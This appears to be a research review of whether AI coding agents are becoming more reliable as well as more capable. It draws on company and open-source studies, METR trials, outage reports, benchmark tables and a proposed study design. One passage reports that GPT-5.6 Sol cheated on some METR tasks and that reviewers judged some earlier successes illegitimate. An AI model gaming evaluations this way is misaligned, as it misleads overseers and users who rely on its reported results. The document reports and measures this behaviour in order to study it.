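None of the accounts covers a second year. Experiments on changing requirements suggest that some of the damage in agents' code appears only when later work builds on it, and Bun's team has barely begun that stage. Sumner plans to turn the literal translation gradually into more natural Rust. The existing tests can check that restructuring, so agents should do it fairly well. New features that users request in the meantime will be harder, particularly those that Node.js doesn't have. A useful measure would be regressions per hundred changes in each release, compared with the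 last year of the Zig version. If that rate stays level or falls while agents write most of the code, it would be far better evidence of reliability than the 11 days in May.

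## What has happened in working software teams

A working team makes each change only once, so researchers studying live projects can't compare the same change made from two versions of the code, as they could in an experiment. Instead, they compare developers or projects before and after they adopted AI tools. Output usually rises a lot in these studies, but the evidence on quality is more mixed. One company didn't have to undo a larger share of its changes, while open-source projects that adopted an earlier tool became more complex and stayed that way.

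### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what followed, using the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company was a favourable setting for AI because it had many new projects and did not limit spending on AI tools.

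The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's share of the increase, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues who weren't using it. By this method, AI raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase appeared among all developers at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether AI caused it. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

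Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share should have risen if the extra changes had been much worse. The researchers estimate that reverts per developer grew about 1.4 times while all pull requests grew about 1.8 times. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these developers seem to have been busier in general.

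Over the study period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90%, but the share of reverts didn't rise with it. This counts against the simplest version of the critics' case, that capable but unreliable agents fill a codebase with changes that teams soon have to remove.

### What the revert figures miss

A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change, rather than correct it with a new change or switch the feature off. The faults that do the most harm on a long project may be among the least likely to be reverted, because other code already depends on the changes that introduced them. He and colleagues say their measures do not cover defects, incidents or maintainability, and they treat the result as evidence only against a sudden drop in quality.

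One reason for caution is that bug fixes per developer grew about 2.6 times, while new features grew 2.1 times. The developers may have been clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones. The researchers couldn't determine which because they didn't have the company's bug reports.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, so even if the same share were reverted, there would be about three times as many reverts. Customers care about how often the product breaks, and that can get worse even if each change is as safe as before.

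The revert figures also reflect the company's whole process, including its reviews. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. If people had been catching many serious faults that nothing else caught, reverts should have risen as people reviewed less. Automated review may have taken over the work, as people who think reliability depends on process would hope, or the agents' changes may have needed less review. The faults reviewers used to catch could also still be in the code.

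After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. But they didn't go through more rounds of revision, which buggier code probably would have needed.

Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference. Still, the result fits Cherny's admission that models make mistakes in large, complicated codebases, and it suggests that gains on new products may not carry over to long-lived ones.

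These developers were not randomly assigned to use AI. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but productive people may use AI more. Developers may also have given AI the safer changes, which would lower the number of reverts.

### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, measured something that reverts don't capture. It identified 806 open-source projects whose files showed that someone had begun using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025, and compared them with 1,380 similar projects that showed no sign of using it.

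In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The gain disappeared after two months, but the side effects lasted. After adoption, on average, an automatic code checker gave 30% more warnings, and the code's total complexity, a score for how hard it is to follow, was 42% higher.

Much of this came from growth in the codebase, since a larger program has more code that can trigger a warning. In a second analysis that adjusted for codebase size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings but still raised complexity by about 9%. The 9% figure is a better estimate of how much more complex the code became for its size.

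Cursor projects that grew more complex later added less code. This supports the critics' claim that bad structure slows later work, which the SlopCodeBench results did not support. But people still did much of the work in the Cursor projects, and complexity may hinder them more than it hinders agents.

But complexity can't explain why the speed gain vanished so quickly. The researchers estimate that canceling the gain would have taken roughly a threefold increase in complexity. They think many developers probably became frustrated with Cursor and used it less or stopped using it.

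The tools in this study date from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and today's agents may write simpler code. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, so many probably lacked the review and testing that a company would have. Early adopters may also differ from other projects in ways that matching doesn't remove. The study doesn't conflict with the steady revert rate at the company, because a team may seldom revert changes and still end up with code that is harder to work on. The researchers at the company didn't measure complexity.

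### From writing code to releasing it

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to measure how far gains in lines of code carried through to published releases. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because many developers in the same year might have been using AI without it showing in the data.

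The table shows the estimated increase in a developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

The researchers estimate that these effects combined, including those of agents that work on their own, raised commits by about 180% and releases by about 30%.

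They explain the difference by the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. Suppose the earlier stage's output is multiplied by *A* and people do no more than before. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, the next stage's output is multiplied by

1 / ∛(0.25 + 0.75/A³)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that increase, the formula predicts 55% more files changed, close to the measured 51%. Applied again at each later stage, it predicts 9% more releases, compared with a measured 10%. However much code increases, the formula predicts that the next stage's output would rise by no more than 59%.

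The newer agents have already passed that limit, with 187% more files changed. This suggests they also do some of the later work, and that the human bottleneck is moving.

The slower growth in releases fits the argument that reliability and speed depend on the whole process, but it doesn't show that the extra code was bad. A project that releases once a month will publish 12 releases a year however much code goes into each, and many websites never publish numbered releases. The release figures also cover only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting the tool, which excludes most of the sample.

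Lines of code, by contrast, can overstate output, because agents often use more of them to do the same work. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic to infer that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the inference.

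Demirer and colleagues also checked whether developers adopt new tools just as they enter a busy period. They ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. A busy period could therefore account for part of the 109% gain from agents, but probably not most of it.

Finally, they looked at whether people used the new software. More new apps have appeared on Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen. A growing share of the new apps have almost no users. Poor quality could be the reason, but good apps may also take longer to find in a crowded store.

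### Why METR had to change its trial

METR ran a randomised trial in 2025, which avoids the problem that developers who adopt AI differ from those who don't. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. With the tools available between February and June, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

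That result comes from tools that are now well out of date. In February 2026, METR (2026) published figures from a second trial, which it had begun in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero.

METR thinks the true gain was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. It is now considering other designs, including shorter experiments with better pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't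 choose.

Both trials measured how long work took, so they show little about reliability. Some participants said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they used AI, but METR didn't report a measurement of this. A randomised trial would also be the best way to find out whether AI-written changes cause more faults, but it is getting harder to find developers willing to do half their work without AI.

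### Outages and their disputed causes

Customers notice outages more than any other kind of failure, but outsiders can rarely establish what caused one. Surveys don't establish the causes either. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey by the research firm Coleman Parkes for Undo, which sells tools for diagnosing software faults. The survey found that agents had sped up coding and moved the bottleneck to debugging, understanding and maintaining the code. That conclusion suits Undo's business, and it rests on respondents' impressions.

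In the same month, *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covered a report in which four in five organisations attributed outages to AI code. Even if they were all right about the cause, we could infer little from this about how reliable the code is. If only one AI-written change in 10,000 caused an outage, a company that made 16,000 such changes would still have an 80% chance of at least one. The company that doubled its output opened about 59,000 pull requests labelled as AI-written during the study, so at that rate it could expect about six outages. To judge reliability, we would need the number of outages per change for both AI-written and human-written code.

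Accounts of Amazon's outages differ widely. In March 2026 its shop stopped working for some customers, and more than 22,000 people reported problems. Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that an internal briefing described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and listed changes made with generative AI among the factors. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* says an outage on 5 March reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders.

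Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools "in any way". It said the cause of that one was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let an engineering team's mistake spread too far. But Fortune (2026) described documents CNBC obtained, in which a senior Amazon executive acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI weren't fully established. The executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

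Amazon's cloud business had faced a similar dispute. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI coding tools had caused at least two outages. Amazon acknowledged one limited disruption in December 2025, which it blamed on a user setting access controls incorrectly.

These accounts may disagree less than they seem to. If an agent does damage because someone gave it too much access, a company can call that user error while a newspaper calls it an AI outage. Amazon sells AI coding tools, so it has a reason to prefer "user error". Either way, Amazon's safeguards let a mistake do more harm than it should have. That supports the case for better process more than it shows how often agents write faulty code.

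In November 2026, seven organisations had major outages within five days. On the 13th, US aviation authorities halted all departures nationwide, and Microsoft's email and meeting services failed. Allen (2026), in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related*, blames executives who cut staff and rely on language models to write code.

Several news reports link outages to AI in a different way. According to Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, AI is uncovering security flaws that IT teams then rush to fix, and some of the fixes cause failures. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that banks and the National Security Agency give a similar explanation. If this explanation is right, the outages are poor evidence about the code that agents write, but they do show what can happen when changes, whoever writes them, arrive faster than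 teams can test them.

Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises the company's initial report, which traced the failure to a fix that Microsoft made to its servers in July. The fix contained a bug that could make the servers lock up under a certain kind of load, and it was in use worldwide for more than three months before the outage. In their study of the company that doubled its output, He and colleagues looked for follow-up repairs within 7 and 14 days, so Microsoft's fix would have counted as a success. An agent's mistake could stay hidden just as long, and most of the studied company's AI-written changes were only a few months old when the study ended.

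## Whether reliability is rising more slowly than test scores

Agents do worse on long projects than their scores on isolated tasks suggest, but the gap could be closing. To find out, researchers need results from at least two generations of models and a fair way to compare gains on different tests.

### One improvement on four scales

Claude Opus 4.7 solved 87.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Fable 5 solved 95.0%. On SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own programs in stages, Snorkel AI lists isolated solve rates of 20.9% for Opus 4.7 and 27.6% for Fable 5.1, a later model in the same line.

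| | SWE-bench Verified | SlopCodeBench, isolated rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 20.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 or 5.1 | 95.0% | 27.6% |
| Gain in percentage points | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Growth in tasks solved | 8% | 32% |
| Share of failures eliminated | 60% | 8% |
| Growth in the odds of success | 2.7 times | 1.4 times |

Scores on SlopCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified rose by about the same number of percentage points. In relative terms, the number of solved tasks grew faster on SlopCodeBench, while failures fell much faster on SWE-bench Verified. Accurate figures can therefore support either the claim that reliability is catching up or the claim that it is falling behind.

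Odds, the number of successes per failure, are probably the fairest of the four scales. Opus 4.7 solved about 7 SWE-bench tasks for every one it failed, and Fable 5 solved 19. Statisticians often assume that a given gain in skill multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on easy and hard tasks. If that holds here, the models improved more on isolated tasks than on staged ones, as the critics would expect.

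The difference could still be chance. Fable 5.1 solved 54 of SlopCodeBench's 196 checkpoints, and Opus 4.7 solved 41. A rough calculation that treats all tasks as independent gives a 95% interval of 0.9 to 2.3 for the improvement on SlopCodeBench and 1.7 to 4.4 for the improvement on SWE-bench Verified. These ranges overlap, and the calculation can't quite rule out equal improvement. Fable 5.1 also ran at a higher effort setting than Opus 4.7 and cost $7.91 per checkpoint, compared with $2.17.

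### What ceilings and chains do to a score

Flawed tasks put a ceiling below 100% on a benchmark's scores, and odds are very sensitive to where that ceiling is. In a study of whether AI progress has sped up, Epoch AI corrected the scores on one benchmark for this by rescaling them:

corrected score = (score − guessing rate) / (ceiling − guessing rate)

Guessing rarely solves a programming task, so the guessing rate here is close to zero. If the true ceiling on SWE-bench Verified were 97%, the odds would have risen by a factor of 5.1 instead of 2.7. If the ceiling on SlopCodeBench's isolated rate were 40%, its odds would have doubled. Nobody knows either ceiling. Leaked answers also distort SWE-bench scores, especially near the top, where a few remembered fixes can remove a large share of the remaining failures.

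Scores for whole chains of changes raise a different problem, because they are comparable with scores for single changes only after both are converted to a success rate per change. Suppose an agent improves from 90% to 95% on each change, with independent mistakes and no repairs. Its chance of getting ten changes in a row right rises from 35% to 60%. That is a gain of 25 points on the chain, compared with 5 on single changes. But the agent has eliminated half of its failures on single changes and only 38% of its failures on chains.

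SlopCodeBench's isolated rate has some of this problem too, because an agent has to pass every test for a checkpoint. If each checkpoint contained 20 independent requirements, for example, the scores of Opus 4.7 and Fable 5.1 would correspond to success rates of 92.5% and 93.8% on each requirement. That is a small improvement, and Fable 5.1 is still far from passing every checkpoint.

### SlopCodeBench in order of release

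The table lists Snorkel AI's results from the oldest model to the newest. The Anthropic models all ran in successive versions of Claude Code, and the OpenAI models all ran in successive versions of Codex. Where a model has several runs, the table shows the standard-prompt run with the best isolated rate.

| Model | Effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
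| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 9.2% | 17.3% | 57.7% | $2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | High | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | $3.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | $2.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | High | 9.7% | 21.9% | 56.1% | $0.85 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | High | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | $0.66 |
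| GPT-5.4 | High | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | $3.84 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 |

Both companies' models have improved on all three rates. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, the odds of an isolated solve doubled and the cost per checkpoint fell by more than half. So agents are getting better at extending their own code, at least on this benchmark.

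The improvement is slow compared with SWE-bench Verified, where the odds of solving a task, based on the best published score, rose fivefold between February and June 2026. It has also been uneven, as the best isolated rate has not risen since GPT-5.6 Sol and the best strict rate has gained only three checkpoints since GPT-5.5. But differences of two or three points mean little, because Opus 5.5 did slightly worse at extra-high effort than at medium effort, which suggests repeated runs of the same model would vary by about that much.

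A fairer comparison uses the same models on two tests where scores are still well below the maximum. GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have each taken SlopCodeBench and Senior SWE-Bench, which consists of isolated tasks from recent pull requests. On Senior SWE-Bench, the share of tasks with a working solution rose from 52.6% to 60.0%, an increase in the odds by a factor of about 1.35. On SlopCodeBench, the odds of an isolated solve rose by a factor of about 1.2. There are too few tasks to tell these two improvements apart, and the effort settings may not have matched. Much of the apparent lag may therefore come from comparing long projects with SWE-bench Verified, an old test on which models already score near the maximum.

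### Evidence from existing projects

SWE-CI, which has agents update existing projects to a later version over many rounds, provides the most optimistic evidence. Chen and colleagues found that each company's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, and that models released in 2026 made markedly larger gains. They conclude that the ability to maintain code is "advancing at an accelerating pace".

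This is direct evidence that agents are improving at maintenance, but it doesn't show that reliability has kept up with capability, because Chen and colleagues didn't compare the gains with the same models' gains on isolated tasks. Their finding is also based on EvoScore, which can hide regressions, and the acceleration depends on models released in the first few months of 2026.

Security is a better example for the critics. Gradient Institute cites a 2025 analysis in which Veracode, a security company, tested code from more than 100 models. About 45% of the samples contained a vulnerability, and the rate had not improved as the models became more capable. The critics' account of training predicts this result if typical training tasks reward working code without checking whether it is secure. But the analysis predates today's agents, Veracode sells products that address the problem, and newer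 models are much better at finding vulnerabilities.

### METR's merge-rate trend

METR's study of maintainers' decisions can test the claim about rates more directly, because the same patches received both an automatic score and a maintainer's decision. METR fitted a straight line to the scores of the five models it tested, by release date. The merge rate, corrected for how often maintainers accept human patches, rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic score. The standard error was 5.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 20 points.

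Without the correction, the difference was 15.5 points a year. Together, the two figures imply that the automatic score rose by about 28 points a year and the corrected merge rate by about 18. Maintainers were therefore accepting more patches over time, though this increase was perhaps smaller than the increase in patches that passed the tests. Relative to their averages, the score and the merge rate rose at about the same pace, because the merge rate was much lower.

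The result also depends on which models and projects are in the sample. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. On Sphinx, merge rates rose more slowly than the automatic score by 21.4 points a year, but on scikit-learn they rose faster by 12.1. METR calls this only weak evidence that merge rates are improving more slowly, which seems right.

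Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* uses the same merge rates to draw a much stronger conclusion, that models' programming ability had not improved for over a year. It tests three descriptions of the data: a steady rise, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. The author fitted each description to four of the five models and measured how well it predicted the remaining model's score. The average squared error was lowest for no change (0.0100), followed by the step (0.0117) and the steady rise (0.0129).

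In more familiar terms, the predictions were typically off by about 11 points for the steady rise and 10 for no change, a tiny difference for a sample of five models. The method also puts the steady rise at a disadvantage, because only one model dates from 2024. Leaving that model out meant predicting its result by extending the line back from four models released within months of each other, which magnifies small errors in a sloped line but not in a flat one.

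The reanalysis shows that five models are too few to establish a rise in merge rates, but it doesn't show that no rise occurred. The maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches also showed some progress. The author acknowledges that nobody has measured merge rates as carefully for models after Sonnet 4.5, and those are the models that matter most now.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure comes closer to separating capability from reliability because METR reports it at two success rates. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is how long a skilled person takes to do the task, not how long the model runs.

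METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, and in simplified form the probability that the agent succeeds on a task of length *h* is

P(h) = 1 / (1 + (h/H)ᵇ)

Here *H* is the 50% horizon, and *b* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, which is H / 4^(1/b). The 50% horizon is therefore 4^(1/b) times the 80% horizon, a ratio that depends only on *b*. If capability were rising faster than reliability, the 50% horizon should grow faster than the 80% horizon, raising the ratio.

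tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists both values for two models from 2025, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives values for later models from METR's data file.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.5 hours | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
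| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

As of October 2026, Mythos Preview was the newest model with both a 50% and an 80% horizon. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon has mostly stayed between 4 and 6.5, with no clear trend. From o3 to Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon grew about 11 times and the 80% horizon about 9 times. This comparison is approximate because METR measured the 2025 models in the first two rows on an earlier set of tasks. METR describes the two trends as very similar and expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

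This counts against the claim that reliability is rising more slowly, at least on METR's tasks. It also shows how much shorter tasks have to be when failure matters. The 50% horizon now doubles about every 129 days, according to Metavert, and a ratio of 5.6 is about two and a half doublings. So if one model can do a task half the time, a model about ten and a half months later would be able to do it four times out of five.

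Many jobs need more than 80% reliability. For Mythos Preview, the curve gives a 95% horizon of about 27 minutes and a 99% horizon of about three and a half minutes. These are extrapolations, and METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But they show how a model with a horizon of more than two working days can still be unsuitable for jobs where one failure in a hundred is too many.

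### How much weight the ratio can bear

Claude Opus 4.6 has the largest ratio in the table, but its 50% horizon could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 61 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) attributes the uncertainty to a shortage of very long tasks, many of which have guessed rather than measured human times. According to Metavert, only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but soon judged that forecast much too conservative.

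Errors in the human times affect the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons less than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. An error that stretches all the times equally would leave the ratio unchanged. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the times for long and short tasks differently.

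The gap in difficulty can also change while the ratio stays steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for them. Difficulty therefore rose much less between 3 and 30 minutes than between 30 minutes and 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in length. The 80% horizons of o3 and GPT-5 are within the 2-to-30-minute range, and those of all the later models in the table are above it, so similar ratios for the two groups may reflect different gaps in difficulty.

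Cheating is a more serious obstacle. Metavert reports that METR couldn't settle on a horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The lowest figure is the most relevant to someone who has to rely on the work, because for them cheating is a failure. Reviewers had also judged at least 16% of earlier models' apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

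Even a perfectly measured time horizon would leave out most of what makes a long project difficult, because METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the agent never has to build on its own earlier work. The 80% horizon is also an imperfect measure of consistency. On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore raise its 80% horizon by learning new kinds of task, without becoming more consistent at those it could already sometimes do.

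*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the update added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. This suggests a large gap in ability on such work, but it doesn't show whether the gap is widening.

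### Horizons on real work

Companies have begun to publish how often agents complete tasks that their own staff assign. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such data from OpenAI and Google with what benchmarks would predict. Naam used a general index of AI capability to estimate that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. The companies' data imply that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are shorter than the estimate by factors of 133 and 177. When Naam compared each company's figure with the estimate for the particular model that company used, the factors fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

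Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than these extrapolations predicted. This is the strongest recent evidence that reliability in real work is lagging. But the benchmark figures are extrapolated to task lengths that METR can barely measure, and the comparison covers only four months. The mix of tasks may also have changed. If researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, the success rate at a given length can stay flat even while the agents become more reliable on any fixed set of tasks.

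Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), which uses data from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at about 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs trained models. The kind of work evidently matters as much as its length, so a change in what people delegate could easily look like a change in reliability.

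### A study that could separate the positions

None of this evidence follows the same models through matched isolated and long-term work over several generations. A study that did would need these features:

- **Private projects.** Researchers commission software that no model could have seen in training. People who will use it write the requirements month by month, without knowing how anyone has implemented the earlier ones.
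- **Two starting points.** Each agent makes every change twice, once from a sound version of the code that people wrote and once from the code it has built up itself.
- **Human teams.** Several teams build the same software from the same monthly requirements, with the tools and reviews they would normally use but without AI.
- **Six months of changes.** Everyone carries their own code forward. Agents could finish in days, but they would receive the requirements in the same order and never see the next month's in advance.
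- **Hidden tests.** People write the tests from the requirements alone, so the tests don't depend on one team's function names or design. Every month's grading also includes the earlier months' tests.
- **Repeated runs at a fixed cost.** Each agent does the whole project at least three times, with the same budget for computing and human review. Otherwise, a newer model might seem more reliable only because it spent more.

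The researchers would run two generations of models in the same harness, since one generation can't show a rate of improvement. Each model would work both alone and within a full process with independent review, automated checks and a person who answers questions about the requirements. At the end, new people and agents would add the same features to every version of the software, to test whether anyone else can maintain it.

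The three positions predict different results:

| Measurement | Coding is largely solved | Capability has outrun reliability | Reliability depends on process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to an agent of starting from its own code | Small, and shrinking in newer models | Large, and shrinking more slowly than failures on isolated tasks | Large for agents alone, small within the process |
| Success over the six months | Steady | Falls as the code grows | Falls for agents alone, steady within the process |
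| Agents compared with human teams | About equal or better | Clearly worse by the end | About equal only within the process |
| What helps most | A newer model | Neither change is enough | Adding the process |

The human teams' results could weaken any of these positions. If the teams' success also fell from month to month, part of any decline in the agents' results would be normal for long projects. If an older model with a good process beat a newer one working alone, that would be strong evidence for the process position. If the newer model working alone matched the human teams throughout, the critics would have to give up the claim that current agents can't maintain software unsupervised, at least for projects of that size.

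### How large the study would have to be

Most of the benchmarks in this dispute are too small to settle it. If an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks, the standard error is 5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to 60%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 50% and 55%, the number of runs needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

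Testing the claim about rates of improvement would take even more runs. Researchers would have to compare four success rates instead of two to show that the gap between isolated and long-term work had changed from one generation of models to the next. Detecting a 5-point change in that gap would take about 3,100 runs for each success rate.

Having agents attempt the same changes from both starting points would reduce these sample sizes. If the two attempts had different outcomes on 20% of changes, about 625 pairs would be enough to detect a 5-point difference between starting points. The Peking University study of agents' own code used this kind of pairing and collected 1,996 pairs, so a study of this size is practical with agents.

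But changes within one project aren't independent, because a single fault can affect many of them. If each project supplies ten changes and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, the researchers need 2.8 times as many changes, or about 4,400 instead of 1,560. Repeating the same project can't replace adding new projects, because every repeat shares that project's peculiarities.

Human teams would be the most expensive part, and each team's six months of work would give only one independent result. Suppose the researchers compared 20 human teams with agents on 20 similar projects, and average success rates had a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. They would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 13 points. The study would show whether agents working alone are much less reliable than ordinary teams, but it could easily miss a difference of 5 points.
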